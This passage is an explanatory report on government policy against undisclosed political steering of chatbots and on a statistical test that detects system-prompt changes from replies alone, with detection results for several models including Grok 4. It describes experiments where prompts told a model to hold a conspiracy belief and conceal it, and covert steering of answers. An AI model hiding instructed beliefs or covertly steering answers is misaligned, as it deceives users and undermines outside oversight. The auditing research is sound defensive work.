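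The White House budget office implemented the order in December 2025 with memorandum M-26-04. Agencies must obtain basic documentation for every model they buy and can ask for more, including information about system prompts.

A secret instruction to favour one party would break the neutrality principle, but the same instruction might comply if users could easily read it. The rule covers only what federal agencies buy, so it would not have required xAI to publish the prompt for its public bot on X.

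*US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports a draft policy of 1 July 2026 from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law. Under the draft, chatbots whose answers reflect "ideological objectives" may break the law against unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC reasons that companies advertise their models as helpful, so consumers expect the most accurate answer available, and a company deceives them if it steers answers towards another goal without disclosing it. The draft also covers companies that "alter or steer" answers to comply with state AI laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*.

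In *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*, Fentonmiller (2026) objects that the draft doesn't identify a single deceived consumer or false advertisement, and that it ignores Supreme Court decisions protecting editorial choices, including one that gave video games full free-speech protection. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) write that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants the FTC to withdraw the draft because the government should not be "the arbiter of truth". Both critics object to the government deciding which answers are accurate. Only requiring companies to publish their chatbots' political instructions would avoid much of that problem, though it could still face a free-speech challenge.

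### Detecting steering from outside

A duty to publish prompts works only if outsiders can check that the published prompt is the one in use. Kröger and Barkett propose a statistical test that needs nothing except the chatbot's replies. They adapted it from a method that Levin and colleagues had designed to reveal whether someone was using a stolen system prompt. The auditor works in four steps:

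1. Ask the chatbot a set of open-ended questions on a sensitive topic, several times each, and save the replies. Repeat this at a later date.
2. Convert every reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the embeddings for each date.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two averages, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.
4. For each question, pool the replies from both dates, divide them at random into two new groups, and recalculate the similarity. Do this many times.

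If the chatbot's behaviour hasn't changed, the similarity between the real dates should be typical of the random divisions. Suppose the similarity between the real dates is 0.91, and only 12 of 1,000 random divisions give a value that low. The p-value is then 12/1,000 = 0.012, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the auditor concludes that the behaviour has changed.

Kröger and Barkett simulated the two dates by switching system prompts themselves. Some of the altered prompts gave the model a religious outlook. Others gave it a belief in a political conspiracy theory and told it not to reveal that belief, while the questions covered only general politics.

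| Altered prompt | Models | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious outlook | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | 222 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
| Hidden conspiracy belief | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | 185 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
| Conservative Christian version of Grok 4's real prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The Grok result is the closest to real use because the prompt was long and came from a deployed product. But all 37 detections involve the same altered prompt, so they show only that the test detects that one alteration consistently. It might miss other changes to a prompt of that length.

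The test detects a change but not what kind. Levin and colleagues found that even spelling mistakes in a system prompt can trigger it, and a harmless change of tone or a newly trained model could do the same. After a positive result, an auditor would need to use a political questionnaire to learn whether the answers had moved left, right or neither. An auditor who checks 20 topics every week at a threshold of 0.05 should also expect about one false alarm a week, even if the company changes nothing. A stricter threshold would reduce that number.

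The method also needs replies from before the steering began. If a company steers its chatbot from the day of release, there is no change for the test to detect. For Grok, an auditor could instead compare the public bot with the version that lacks xAI's editorial instructions, as the New York Times did with its questionnaire. Most companies offer no such version, and an auditor can't assume that an API adds no instructions, given the unseen tokens in Convovo's requests.
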